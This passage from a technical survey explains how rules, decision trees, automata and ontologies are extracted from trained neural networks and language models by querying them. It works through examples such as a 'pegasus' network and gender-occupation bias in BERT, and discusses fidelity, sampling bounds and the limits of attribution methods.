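| Membership 2 | *horse*, *wings*, *barn* true; *pegasus* unknown | Accept | "horse, wings, barn → false" fails |
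| Equivalence 2 | "horse, wings, barn → pegasus" | Counterexample {horse, wings} | The intersection with the entry in S is {horse, wings}, which is smaller |
| Membership 3 | *horse*, *wings* true; *pegasus*, *barn* false | Reject | {horse, wings} replaces the entry in S |
| Membership 4 | *horse*, *wings* true; *pegasus* false; *barn* unknown | Reject | "horse, wings → pegasus" holds |
| Membership 5 | *horse*, *wings* true; *barn* false; *pegasus* unknown | Accept | "horse, wings → barn" fails |
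| Membership 6 | *horse*, *wings* true; *pegasus*, *barn* unknown | Accept | "horse, wings → false" fails |
| Equivalence 3 | "horse, wings → pegasus" | Yes | The learner returns this rule |

The run takes three equivalence queries and six membership queries. A learner that stored earlier results could skip three of the membership queries. Queries 1 and 3 repeat the two counterexamples, which the network is already known to reject, and the answer to query 6 follows from query 2. If the teacher had returned {horse, wings} as the first counterexample, two equivalence queries and three membership queries would have been enough.

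Running the network on all 16 assignments would have taken hardly longer, so the method saves little on a network this small. LRN\* used five more membership queries than the HORN1 run and two fewer equivalence queries. This is preferable when the teacher is a network, since a membership query takes one run of the network and an equivalence query is much harder to answer.

The run also depended on the network following a Horn rule. Blum and colleagues consider this very unlikely for real networks, and even a single unit can break the condition. A unit that computes 0.5 − horse + wings + barn rejects a horse that has neither wings nor a barn, which is the rule "horse → wings or barn". When LRN\* receives the counterexample {horse}, it tries possible conclusions. "Horse → wings" fails because the unit accepts a horse with only a barn, and "horse → barn" fails because it accepts a horse with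 only wings. "Horse → pegasus" and "horse → false" also fail. The learner has no rule to add, so it repeats its equivalence query, and the teacher can return {horse} forever. Blum and colleagues' modified algorithm always stops and returns the closest Horn approximation.

Persia and Ozaki widen the range of rules instead. They double the number of variables by giving each one a partner that stands for its negation, and they assume that a variable and its partner together imply "false". The troublesome rule then becomes "horse, no-wings → barn", which has a single conclusion and only unnegated conditions.

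### Replacing the equivalence query with samples

A network computes an output for one input at a time and cannot compare its behaviour with a rule set. If the network is a black box, proving that the rules match it everywhere requires running every possible input. A teacher who already had the target as Horn rules could check a proposed rule set quickly, because comparing two sets of Horn rules is easy, but extraction would then be unnecessary.

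Angluin's paper of 1988 offers a substitute, which she suggested for human experts who could not be expected to answer equivalence queries correctly. The learner draws inputs at random, obtains the target's answer for each, and compares it with the answer its rules give. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner proceeds as though the teacher had said "yes". Persia and Ozaki do the same with a network, and give the number of samples that is sufficient:

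(1/ε) · log₂(|H| / δ)

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the final rules may disagree with the network, δ is the probability of exceeding that share, and |H| is the number of logically different rule sets the learner could return. A rule set that is wrong on more than ε of inputs passes one random test with probability below 1 − ε, and q independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)^q. Multiplying (1 − ε)^q by |H| bounds the probability that any such rule set passes all q tests, and the formula makes q large enough to keep this bound below δ.

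For Horn rules over n variables, Persia and Ozaki estimate |H| as 2 to the power C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Ten variables give C(10, 5) = 252, so |H| ≈ 2²⁵². With ε = δ = 0.1, the sample size is

10 · (252 + log₂ 10) ≈ 2,554

The estimate of |H| is too low for small n. With two variables it gives 4, but 14 different Horn rule sets exist. A larger |H| would raise the figure, although the formula already makes it higher than necessary by using log₂ where a natural logarithm would suffice.

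A bigger difficulty is that ten variables have only 1,024 complete assignments, though they have 59,049 (3¹⁰) partial ones. A learner that needed only complete assignments could test them all, using fewer than half as many examples, and be certain. Adding a variable for the negation of each of the ten raises n to 20 and the sample size to about 1.85 million, which is still more than the roughly 1.05 million complete assignments of 20 variables. Persia and Ozaki found the formula unusable for their own experiment, which had 204 variables.

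Angluin's version of the argument avoids |H| altogether. The learner settles on its rules first and then draws a fresh sample to test them, so the sample has to expose only one bad rule set and not all possible ones. To keep the total risk below δ over many tests, the i-th test may fail with probability δ/2ⁱ, which requires

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

samples. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 30 for the first test, 37 for the second and 717 for the hundredth, however many variables there are.

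Either way, the rules are no longer guaranteed to be exactly equivalent to the network. They are *probably approximately correct*, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they disagree with the network on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from the distribution that supplied the samples. This guarantee can be of very little use on the pegasus network. Suppose each variable in a sample is true, false or unknown with equal probability. The network rejects only samples in which *horse* and *wings* are true and *pegasus* is false, or 1 in 27. A first test with 30 samples misses all of these about a third of the time, and the learner then returns no rules. This result is within the guarantee, because an empty rule set accepts every input and so is wrong on only 3.7% of them, which is below the ε of 10%.

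Borchmann and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the target accepts only a tiny fraction of all assignments, so a rule set that rejects everything also has a tiny error. They propose a stricter measure, which compares the conclusions that follow from the same facts under two rule sets. A rule set that rejects everything fails this test because a contradiction follows from any starting point. On the pegasus network, though, the empty rule set, which accepts everything, has an error of 2 in 16 on complete assignments by either measure, because it gives the wrong conclusions only for {horse, wings} and {horse, wings, barn}.

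A smaller ε makes such failures less likely, but the guarantee still depends on the sampling distribution. With 100 true-or-false features, all the patients who have ever lived would be a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, so a rule set that passes a test on uniformly random assignments could still be wrong about every patient. Sampling from patient records would make the guarantee apply to typical patients, but the learner would then rarely test the unusual combinations it was supposed to find.

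## What query-based extraction has recovered from real networks

The idea of explaining a trained network by querying it dates from the 1990s. Methods such as KT searched a network's weights for combinations that guarantee an output. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) instead treated extraction as a learning problem. Its learner fits rules to labelled examples, and the network can label as many inputs as the learner needs. Craven and Shavlik extracted both ordinary if-then rules and M-of-N rules, and found the approach more efficient than conventional searches.

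Learning from a network can be useful even when training data exist. Ozaki's 2024 overview, *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, points out that the data may be secret, that training a second model on them may require too many resources, and that the second model might not share the network's biases.

### Decision trees

Trepan, which followed in 1995, produces a decision tree. An ordinary tree-learning program divides the training examples at every test, so the tests near the bottom of the tree rest on only a few examples. As Craven and Shavlik explain in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Trepan avoids this by asking the network to label new inputs wherever the tree needs them. It repeats four steps:

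1. *Choose a leaf to expand.* Each leaf n has the priority reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and is right on 90% of them has priority 0.04. It comes before a leaf that receives 5% and is right on half, which has priority 0.025.
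2. *Generate inputs.* Trepan draws a random value for each feature, following that feature's distribution in the training data. It makes sure that the input passes every test on the way to the leaf, and the network supplies the label.
3. *Choose a test.* Trepan finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to improve it into an M-of-N test by adding one condition at a time, either leaving M as it is or raising it by one.
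4. *Decide whether to stop.* A new leaf needs no further tests if nearly all inputs that reach it get the same answer from the network. Trepan keeps sampling until it is confident of this. The user can also limit the size of the tree.

Trepan would need only one test for the pegasus network, "at least 1 of pegasus, not horse and not wings", whereas a tree with one condition per test needs up to three. If all 16 assignments are equally likely, Trepan could start building this test with "pegasus", which is as good a first condition as any. Adding "not horse" separates the accepted descriptions from the rejected ones better, and adding "not wings" separates them completely.

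Craven and Shavlik tried Trepan on four tasks with 13 to 64 features and 303 to 20,000 examples. Trepan used at least 1,000 inputs for each test in the tree, and trees could have at most 15 tests. They compared the results with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Trepan fidelity where the network errs | Tests per tree, C4.5 and Trepan |
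|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% | 17.5 and 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% | 11.2 and 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% | 155.0 and 10.0 |
| Voting records | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% | 20.1 and 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, especially for protein-coding DNA. But M-of-N tests are longer than ordinary ones, and the ten tests for protein-coding DNA contained 36 conditions on average. Craven and Shavlik used such counts to measure comprehensibility and did not ask people to read the trees.

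They do not report fidelity on the inputs that the network gets wrong, but for tasks with two classes it follows from their other figures. The share of inputs on which the network and the tree are both wrong is

(fidelity + 100% − network accuracy − tree accuracy) / 2

The promoter network is wrong on 9.4% of inputs, and the tree makes the same error on 3.75%. The tree thus reproduces about 40% of the network's errors and gives the correct answer on the rest, so someone who audited the network by reading the tree would miss most of its mistakes. The severity of this problem varies. Towell and Shavlik's rules for a different promoter network reproduced only 10% of its errors, while the heart-disease tree reproduced about 90% of its network's errors.

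Trepan can also generate unrealistic inputs because it draws each feature separately. If every pegasus in the training data were a winged horse, Trepan would still generate pegasuses without wings. These inputs reveal how the network treats unusual combinations, but the tree may also include tests for inputs that never occur.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Trepan and the Horn algorithms need a fixed list of features. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state h:

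hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ₊₁ is the next symbol and g is the function the network has learned. After the last symbol, the network uses h to accept or reject the sequence.

A *finite automaton* is a natural way to describe such behaviour. It has a limited number of states and a table showing which state each symbol leads to, and it accepts a sequence that ends in one of its accepting states. Two states are enough to recognise sequences with an even number of 1s, because each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

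In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata with L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. Like her later algorithm for Horn rules, L\* uses membership and equivalence queries. It treats two prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that the network accepts after one and rejects after the other, and then it adds a state.

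To answer equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton from the network's hidden states. They divide the possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of the automaton. If this automaton and the one from L\* disagree about a sequence, at least one of them is wrong about the network. The search for a counterexample works as follows:

1. Put all hidden states into one region.
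2. Follow both automata in parallel, one symbol at a time. If the network and the L\* automaton give different answers for a sequence on the way, that sequence is a counterexample.
3. Look for two sequences, u and v, that end in the same region but in different states of the L\* automaton. Since L\* never proposes redundant states, there is some continuation s for which its automaton gives different answers to us and vs. The region automaton gives the same answer to both.
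4. Run the network on us and vs. If the L\* automaton is wrong about either, return that sequence as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network really does distinguish u from v, so split the region between their hidden states and start exploring again.

Every counterexample found this way is real, and every state in the extracted automaton reflects a difference in the network's answers. The two automata can still agree with each other and both be wrong about the network. The search also uses hidden states, so it combines pedagogical and decompositional extraction. An auditor who can only send inputs to an online service could not use it.

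The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages whose automata have at most five states, and recovered the correct automaton from each network in under 2 seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random automata and gave each extraction up to 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton exactly matched the language the network had been trained on. One extraction stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. An older method, which splits the range of every hidden value in half, could not finish on comparable networks in 1,000 seconds, and its incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

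Another experiment compared this search for counterexamples with random sampling. Two networks learned to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z, with 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training sequences. Randomly chosen sequences are almost never balanced, so they rarely reveal how a network handles deeply nested parentheses. In 400 seconds, L\* with random sampling produced automata that handled parentheses nested two or three deep and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training sequences. With the region method, the automata handled a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98%. Both methods used L\* on the same networks, so the difference came from how they found counterexamples.

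The region method also found an unbalanced sequence that one of these networks accepted, although the network had made no mistakes in training. A network for recognising simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences, yet it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. The method found each of these within a few seconds, whereas random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied.

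However, L\* did not extract a usable automaton from the email network. After about three minutes it proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training data was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues report that this happens whenever a network has failed to learn its intended language. L\* keeps adding states to account for the network's irregularities until time runs out. The method can thus describe a network that behaves simply, but it is likely to recover only individual errors from a badly trained one.

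For some networks, a teacher that can read the weights can answer an equivalence query exactly. Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, used a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exists. Their method turns a binarised network, whose internal values can each be only one of two options, into a decision diagram for a chosen region of inputs. The diagram is a chart of yes-or-no tests in a fixed order, with branches that can merge. A computer can use it to quickly count the inputs in the region that violate a requirement and find what they have in common. For the pegasus network, it could find that 2 of the 16 assignments lead to rejection and that both contain *horse* and *wings*.

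### Rules from the records of liver-cancer patients

Persia and Ozaki tested LRN\* on medical data, with random samples in place of equivalence queries. They started from the records of 165 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. Of these, 102 survived at least a year after diagnosis and 63 did not. The records have 49 features, and about 10% of the values are missing. Only 8 patients have a complete record, so partial assignments suit these data.

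The features had to become true-or-false variables. Persia and Ozaki divided each of the 26 numerical features, such as the concentration of iron in the blood, into "low", "middle" and "high", which gives 78 variables. The 23 yes-or-no features and one variable for survival bring the total to 102. They then added a variable for the negation of each one, making 204.

Persia and Ozaki first turned each patient's record into a rule, for example that a person with medium haemoglobin, no obesity and all the other recorded values survives. To form the target, they combined these rules with rules that no variable and its partner can both be true. They then generated 200 partial assignments that satisfied the target and 200 that violated it, and trained the network to tell them apart. The network therefore took survival as an input and classified whole descriptions as consistent or inconsistent with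 the records, instead of predicting survival directly. The best of 4,080 combinations of architecture and learning rate had five hidden layers and an accuracy of 96%.

Because the target rules are known in this design, the extracted rules can be compared with them as well as with the network, which is rarely possible with a network trained on real data. Persia and Ozaki let LRN\* make at most 100 equivalence queries. For comparison, they trained a decision tree on the network's answers, using a program that updates the tree as new examples arrive. They measured how often each pair disagreed on a new random sample.

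| Compared | Share of inputs on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| Extracted rules and network | 5.8% |
| Target and network | 6.0% |
| Extracted rules and target | 9.2% |
| Decision tree and target | 8.4% |

The extracted rules had a fidelity of 94.2%, so they disagreed with the network on 5.8% of inputs. The tree was slightly more accurate on the target than the rules were, but Persia and Ozaki do not report how often it disagreed with the network. When the tree and the network disagree on an input, exactly one of them disagrees with the target. Based on the published figures, they must therefore disagree on between 2.4% and 14.4% of inputs, so the tree could describe the network much better or much worse than the rules do.

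Persia and Ozaki also do not report the score of an empty rule set, which accepts every input and so would disagree with the network only on inputs that the network rejects. They say these are relatively few but do not give their share of the sample. If the network rejected 6% of the inputs, an empty rule set would do almost as well as the extracted one.

Twenty of the extracted rules were also in the target, which shows that LRN\* can recover particular rules from a network. But these rules had around 40 conditions each, and a typical patient has about 44 recorded features. A rule of this length comes close to describing one patient and is unlikely to express a general medical pattern. Such rules also have little effect on the overall figures, because random inputs almost never violate them. If each variable were true, false or unknown with equal probability, fewer than one in 10¹⁹ random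 inputs would violate a given rule with 40 conditions.

LRN\* took about 60 hours and the tree about 120. This does not show that LRN\* is faster in general, because the two programs stopped for different reasons. LRN\* had a limit of 100 equivalence queries, while the tree trained until it classified every example in a sample correctly.

Sample size was a difficulty throughout. The standard formula would have required more than 10⁶⁰ examples per equivalence query, so Persia and Ozaki chose a smaller number. When the sample was too small, the learner often found no counterexample and stopped with few rules or none. Persia and Ozaki also noticed that training networks on examples with more missing values improved both the networks' accuracy and the extracted rules. A rejected example with many unknowns is more informative because it shows that the few known values are enough to break a rule.

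### When a network follows no set of Horn rules

Persia and Ozaki built their target out of Horn rules, so the network had such rules to learn. Blum and colleagues studied what a learner can recover when the network may not have had Horn rules to learn. Any set of accepted assignments has a *Horn envelope*, the set of all Horn rules that every accepted assignment satisfies, written with as few rules as possible. It is the closest Horn description that accepts every assignment the network accepts.

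A network with inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* might accept an assignment exactly when *a* is false and at least one of *b* and *c* is true. It would then accept 6 of the 16 assignments. The first condition is the Horn rule "*a* → false", but the second cannot be expressed with Horn rules. The network accepts {*b*} and {*c*}, the assignments where only *b* or only *c* is true, and any Horn rules that accept both must also accept their intersection, the empty assignment. The envelope is therefore "*a* → false", which accepts the network's 6 assignments plus the empty one and {*d*}, for a total of 8.

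An envelope can lose every rule a unit follows and still have high fidelity. The unit described earlier, which follows the rule "horse → wings or barn", accepts {horse, wings} and {horse, barn}, so the envelope must also accept their intersection, {horse}. The same argument applies to {horse, pegasus}, the only other assignment the unit rejects. The envelope therefore accepts all 16 assignments and has no rules, but its fidelity is still 87.5% because the unit accepts 14 of them.

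Blum and colleagues' algorithm learns the envelope by recording the accepted assignments it encounters. If a rejected assignment is the intersection of some of these, no Horn rule can exclude it, so the algorithm sets it aside and continues. The number of queries grows with the number of assignments that the envelope wrongly accepts. When there are few, the algorithm is fast and the envelope is a good approximation. In the worst case, the algorithm needs exponential time.

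They also prove that this slowness is hard to avoid. If an algorithm could always learn envelopes in polynomial time, it could be used to learn arbitrary logical formulas from the same queries, which is a notoriously hard problem. Like Persia and Ozaki, they add a second variable for each original one to represent its negation. This turns each rule of the original formula into a Horn rule, and one can reconstruct the formula from the envelope.

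### Gender and occupation in BERT models

Blum and colleagues applied the approach to the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, four language models that fill in missing words. The learner worked with 26 true-or-false variables for a person's period of birth, continent, occupation and gender. For a membership query, a program turned the first three attributes into a sentence with a missing pronoun, such as one about a dancer "born after 1970 in Africa". The query counted as accepted if the pronoun the model scored highest matched the person's gender.

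The rule "nurse, male → false" therefore means that the model does not choose "he" for a nurse, whatever the period or continent. For one sentence about a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, the model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%. Blum and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on each model with each limit of 50, 100 and 200 equivalence queries. The table gives rules about six groups. Each rule appeared in at least seven of the ten runs with the 200-query limit. "Never" marks a combination that a rule excludes.

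| Occupation and gender | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female priest, footballer, banker or mathematician | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Male nurse | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Female lawyer | Never | Only in Australia | Never | Never |
| Female diplomat | Never | Never | Never | Only in Oceania |
| Male dancer | Never in Europe, North America or South America | Never | Never in Africa or Oceania | Never |
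| Male fashion designer | No such rule | Only in the Americas, before 1875 | Never in Australia | Never |

The five combinations in the first two rows appeared in all ten runs for every model. Both base models excluded women from six occupations altogether, but men only from nursing.

These results confirm a bias that the researchers already knew about. They had chosen the ten occupations from a list of 60 because a simpler test, which averaged the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", had shown a clear bias in those ten. The rules add detail that is lost in the average. For example, BERT-large chooses "she" for lawyers only when the sentence mentions Australia.

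The experiment does not show that queries save work. The template has 5 periods, 9 continents and 10 occupations, plus an "unknown" option for each of these three attributes, so it can produce only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences. A table of the model's answers to all of them would contain everything the learner could find out. A run with 200 equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours, depending on the model. The method's contribution here is a short summary of the 660 answers.

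### Ontologies from larger language models

In later work, Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi (2024) reported early experiments in which a learner asked language models about an *ontology*, a formal description of how the terms in a field are related. An ontology might state that algae are plants, or that conifers are gymnosperms that bear cones.

Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025) carried out a larger study in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*. EL is a simple logic for ontologies, often used for medical ones. The program posed each membership query to the model as a question, such as "Can Algae be considered a subcategory of Plant?" To replace an equivalence query, it asked the model about a random sample of statements and compared the answers with what followed from the ontology learned so far. For an ontology about animals, the sample contained 542 of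 6,936 possible statements.

Magnini and colleagues tried to reconstruct five small ontologies that people had written. The teachers were four open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters: Mistral, Mixtral, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of learned statements that are correct with the share of correct statements that the program learned. A score of 1 is perfect.

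Averaged over models and prompts, the scores ranged from 0.28 for a cell ontology to 0.48 for a football ontology. Mixtral achieved the best result on the animal ontology, 0.78, but one configuration of it learned nothing about cells. Mistral scored between 0.25 and 0.43 on nine modules of a medical ontology, and a tenth module exhausted the computer's memory. When a program with full knowledge of the ontology answered the questions, the scores were at least 0.88 for the small ontologies and above 0.95 for the medical ones. The algorithm and its random samples therefore worked well, and most of the shortfall came from the models' answers. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones might answer better.

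These scores measure accuracy, not fidelity, because they compare the learned ontology with an original written by people. Mistral's answers led to the false statement that carnivores are mammals. If Mistral consistently answers this way, the statement still describes the model correctly. Its answers also led to the true statement that a carnivore is an animal that eats some animal, which counted as a mistake because it did not follow from the original ontology. Judging the method as a way of interpreting Mistral would require testing how well the learned ontology predicts the model's answers to new questions, which the study does not report.

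### Vocabulary, encoding, sampling and inconsistent answers

In all these experiments, people decided in advance which terms the extracted description could use. Magnini and colleagues gave their program the names of all the concepts and relations, so it only had to find the connections between them. A learner cannot discover that a network depends on something if the learner has no variable for it. For example, Blum and colleagues collected records from Wikidata that included people's names, but their template left the names out. No rule could therefore mention a person's name, even though it probably has a strong effect on the pronoun that a language model chooses.

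The translation between variables and inputs also affects the result. Persia and Ozaki trained their network for the experiment, with "low", "middle" and "high" as inputs, but a network already in use would more likely take a number. In their example, a patient who smokes up to 50 packs of cigarettes per year counts as "low". To query an ordinary network about "low", a program would have to choose a particular number, and the resulting rule might hold for 10 packs but not for 45. The wording of the query matters with language models. Blum and colleagues cite evidence that changing the grammatical tense alters the link between gender and occupation in such tests. In Magnini and colleagues' study, asking the same questions in ordinary English instead of a formal notation raised the average F1 score from 0.26 to 0.51 under the simpler of two sets of instructions.

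The experiment with parentheses showed that random sampling is a weak substitute for equivalence queries when the inputs that matter are rare. Limiting the number of queries creates another problem, because the guarantee that a rule set is probably approximately correct applies only if the learner stops after a large enough sample contained no counterexample. If it stops because it has used up its 100 or 200 queries, its last rule set has not passed any test. Blum and colleagues found additional rules when they raised the limit from 100 to 200, so at least some of their shorter runs had ended too soon.

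Finally, the algorithms assume that all the answers fit some target of the right kind, and a real network's answers may not. Ozaki notes that L\* assumes a finite automaton can describe the teacher's language, and that the experiments of Weiss and colleagues violated this assumption. Language models can contradict themselves more directly, and may change their answer to a repeated question. Magnini and colleagues kept only the first answer to each question and counted any reply other than "true" or "false" as "false". Some models tended to answer "true" to any long question, so their program broke long questions into shorter ones where the logic allowed it. If a model affirmed several statements but denied something that followed from them, the program treated the denied statement as true. Its ontologies were therefore always consistent, but could contain statements the model had rejected.

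## Whether whole-model or single-prediction explanations tell us more

Query-based extraction aims to describe a whole network. People who prefer local explanations object that a deep network is too complicated to describe with a rule set short enough to read, so the best anyone can do is explain one prediction at a time. People who prefer global explanations reply that explanations of individual cases do not reveal the policy behind them, because the next case may be different.

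### How short a faithful rule set can be

A surrogate should be both faithful and simple, and these aims often conflict. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as one problem, which is to find the surrogate g that minimises

error(g) + λ · size(g)

The error measures how badly g matches the network. The size can be the number of rules or conditions, or the depth of a tree. λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a smaller g.

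For the pegasus network, "accept everything" has no conditions and is wrong on 12.5% of assignments. "Reject if horse" is wrong on 37.5%, and "reject if horse and wings" is wrong on 12.5%. Only the full rule, "reject if horse and wings and not pegasus", has no error. If each condition adds a penalty of λ to the error rate, the full rule's total is 3λ, which beats "accept everything" only when λ is below about 0.042. When λ is larger, meaning a stronger preference for short explanations, the best surrogate is "accept everything", which contains no rule.

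For some networks, no short list of if-then rules is accurate. Suppose a network has 20 true-or-false inputs and accepts when an even number of them are true. Changing any one input changes the output, so every correct rule must mention all 20, and a complete list of acceptance rules has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries. But the short description "accept if an even number are true" is also complete, and a two-state automaton can express it. Whether a readable global explanation exists therefore depends partly on the language of the explanation. Local explanations of this network are also limited, because a sufficient reason for one prediction must include all 20 values and so applies to no other input.

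Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single decision tree can match a deep network, but they give no measurements to support this. They also note that most global rule methods date from the early years of neural networks and were usually tested only on small data sets.

Newer measurements show that a longer rule list can be less faithful to the network. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from networks that classify the points of a graph. On Cora, a data set of scientific papers linked by citations, its method AXSGC reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while LogicXGNN reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, another citation data set, AXSGC reached 99.9% with 31 rules and LogicXGNN 69.7% with 153. A long, unfaithful rule list can thus result from the extraction method. However, SGCs are deliberately simple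 networks with no nonlinear functions between their layers, so these results do not refute the doubt about deep networks.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests a way to separate the two causes. Existing programs search for the best decision tree of a limited size for a set of labelled data. If the network supplies the labels, these programs can find the most faithful small tree for those inputs, and any remaining error is due to the size limit. The survey also describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a collection of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical behaviour. That guarantee does not cover neural networks, and the smallest tree may still be too large to read.

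*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people to work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand. Participants took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations grew.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss something important. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicts medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.9186, but predicted the actual costs poorly. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed may have been what made the network useful.

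Local surrogates also become less faithful as networks get deeper. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well three kinds of surrogate fitted networks of increasing complexity around single inputs. The fit of LIME's usual linear model fell fastest. Ordinary decision trees did better at first, but their fit levelled off or dropped once the network had two or three layers. Neural decision trees, which use gradual splits instead of sharp ones, stayed faithful for longer as complexity grew. But gradual splits are harder to read than yes-or-no tests, so local surrogates also involve a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity.

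### Combining explanations of single predictions

Advocates of global explanation are right that a few explained cases cannot establish a general policy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that no number of reassuring attribution maps proves that a network never relies on a shortcut. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.) But researchers can choose cases systematically or look for patterns across thousands of them.

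LIME's *submodular pick* chooses a small set of predictions for a person to read. It first explains many predictions and gives each feature an importance based on its scores across all of them. It then repeatedly picks the prediction whose explanation adds the most importance not yet covered. Suppose the importances of four words are 3 for "Posting", 2 for "Host", 1 for "Re" and 2 for "God". One explanation uses "Posting" and "Host", another "Posting" and "Re", and a third only "God". The method picks the first, which covers 5. The second would then add only 1, for "Re", so the method picks the third, which adds 2. This reduces repetition, but a feature that matters only in rare cases gets a low importance and may never appear.

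*SpRAy* (spectral relevance analysis) groups attribution maps instead. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describe the procedure:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of interest, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network.
2. Shrink the maps by adding up the scores in small blocks of pixels.
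3. Compare all pairs of maps and link the most similar ones.
4. Use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
5. Look at the images in each group to work out what the network relied on.

The reproducibility study tested SpRAy on handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red, and all other images were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clear groups, one where the network recognised the digit by its colour and one where it used the shape. Someone who examined only a few white zeros would have concluded that the network had learned to recognise zeros by shape. Because the colour shortcut was planted, the test shows that SpRAy can recover a known problem, but not how often it would miss an unknown one. If none of the supplied images triggers a shortcut, no group can form for it.

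Sufficient reasons are easier to combine than attributions because each one specifies which inputs it covers. On the pegasus network, "horse absent" guarantees acceptance for 8 of the 16 assignments. Adding "wings absent" raises the coverage to 12, and "pegasus present" raises it to 14. The sufficient reason for rejection, "horse and wings present, pegasus absent", covers the last 2. Together, these four local explanations form a complete global one. However, the rare rejections are hard to find, since an auditor who explains five predictions chosen at random has a 51% chance of seeing none.

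AXSGC also starts from sufficient reasons for single predictions. Those explanations come with guarantees, but according to *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, the global rules built from them do not. Rules generalised from explained cases therefore still need to be tested for fidelity.

### What an attribution can fail to reveal

Combining local explanations helps only if each one is informative. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution shows how the output would change if one feature changed. A loan applicant who wonders whether a higher credit score would help needs this information, as does an auditor who suspects that a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

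Their theorem covers all attribution methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the difference from the reference) and *linear*, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- *A reference further away.* The feature can vary around the input, and the reference includes values outside the range the user is asking about. A black image usually satisfies this.
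- *A flexible class of models.* The network could behave in any of the ways under consideration near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. The *specificity* of the user's test is its guaranteed chance of recognising the first kind, and its *sensitivity* is its guaranteed chance of recognising the second. The theorem states that

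specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 50% on both. No test based only on these attributions can guarantee a better combination.

Two functions can receive the same attribution score at an input even if they behave differently near it. Let A(x) = x, and let B(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75 and 3 − 2x after that. Both equal 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Any complete attribution method therefore gives x a score of 1 for both, because the score must equal the total change in output from the reference. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A and lowers B, so the score doesn't show what the user wants to know, which is how the output changes near the input.

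The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests may understate how useful saliency maps are, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a map by region.

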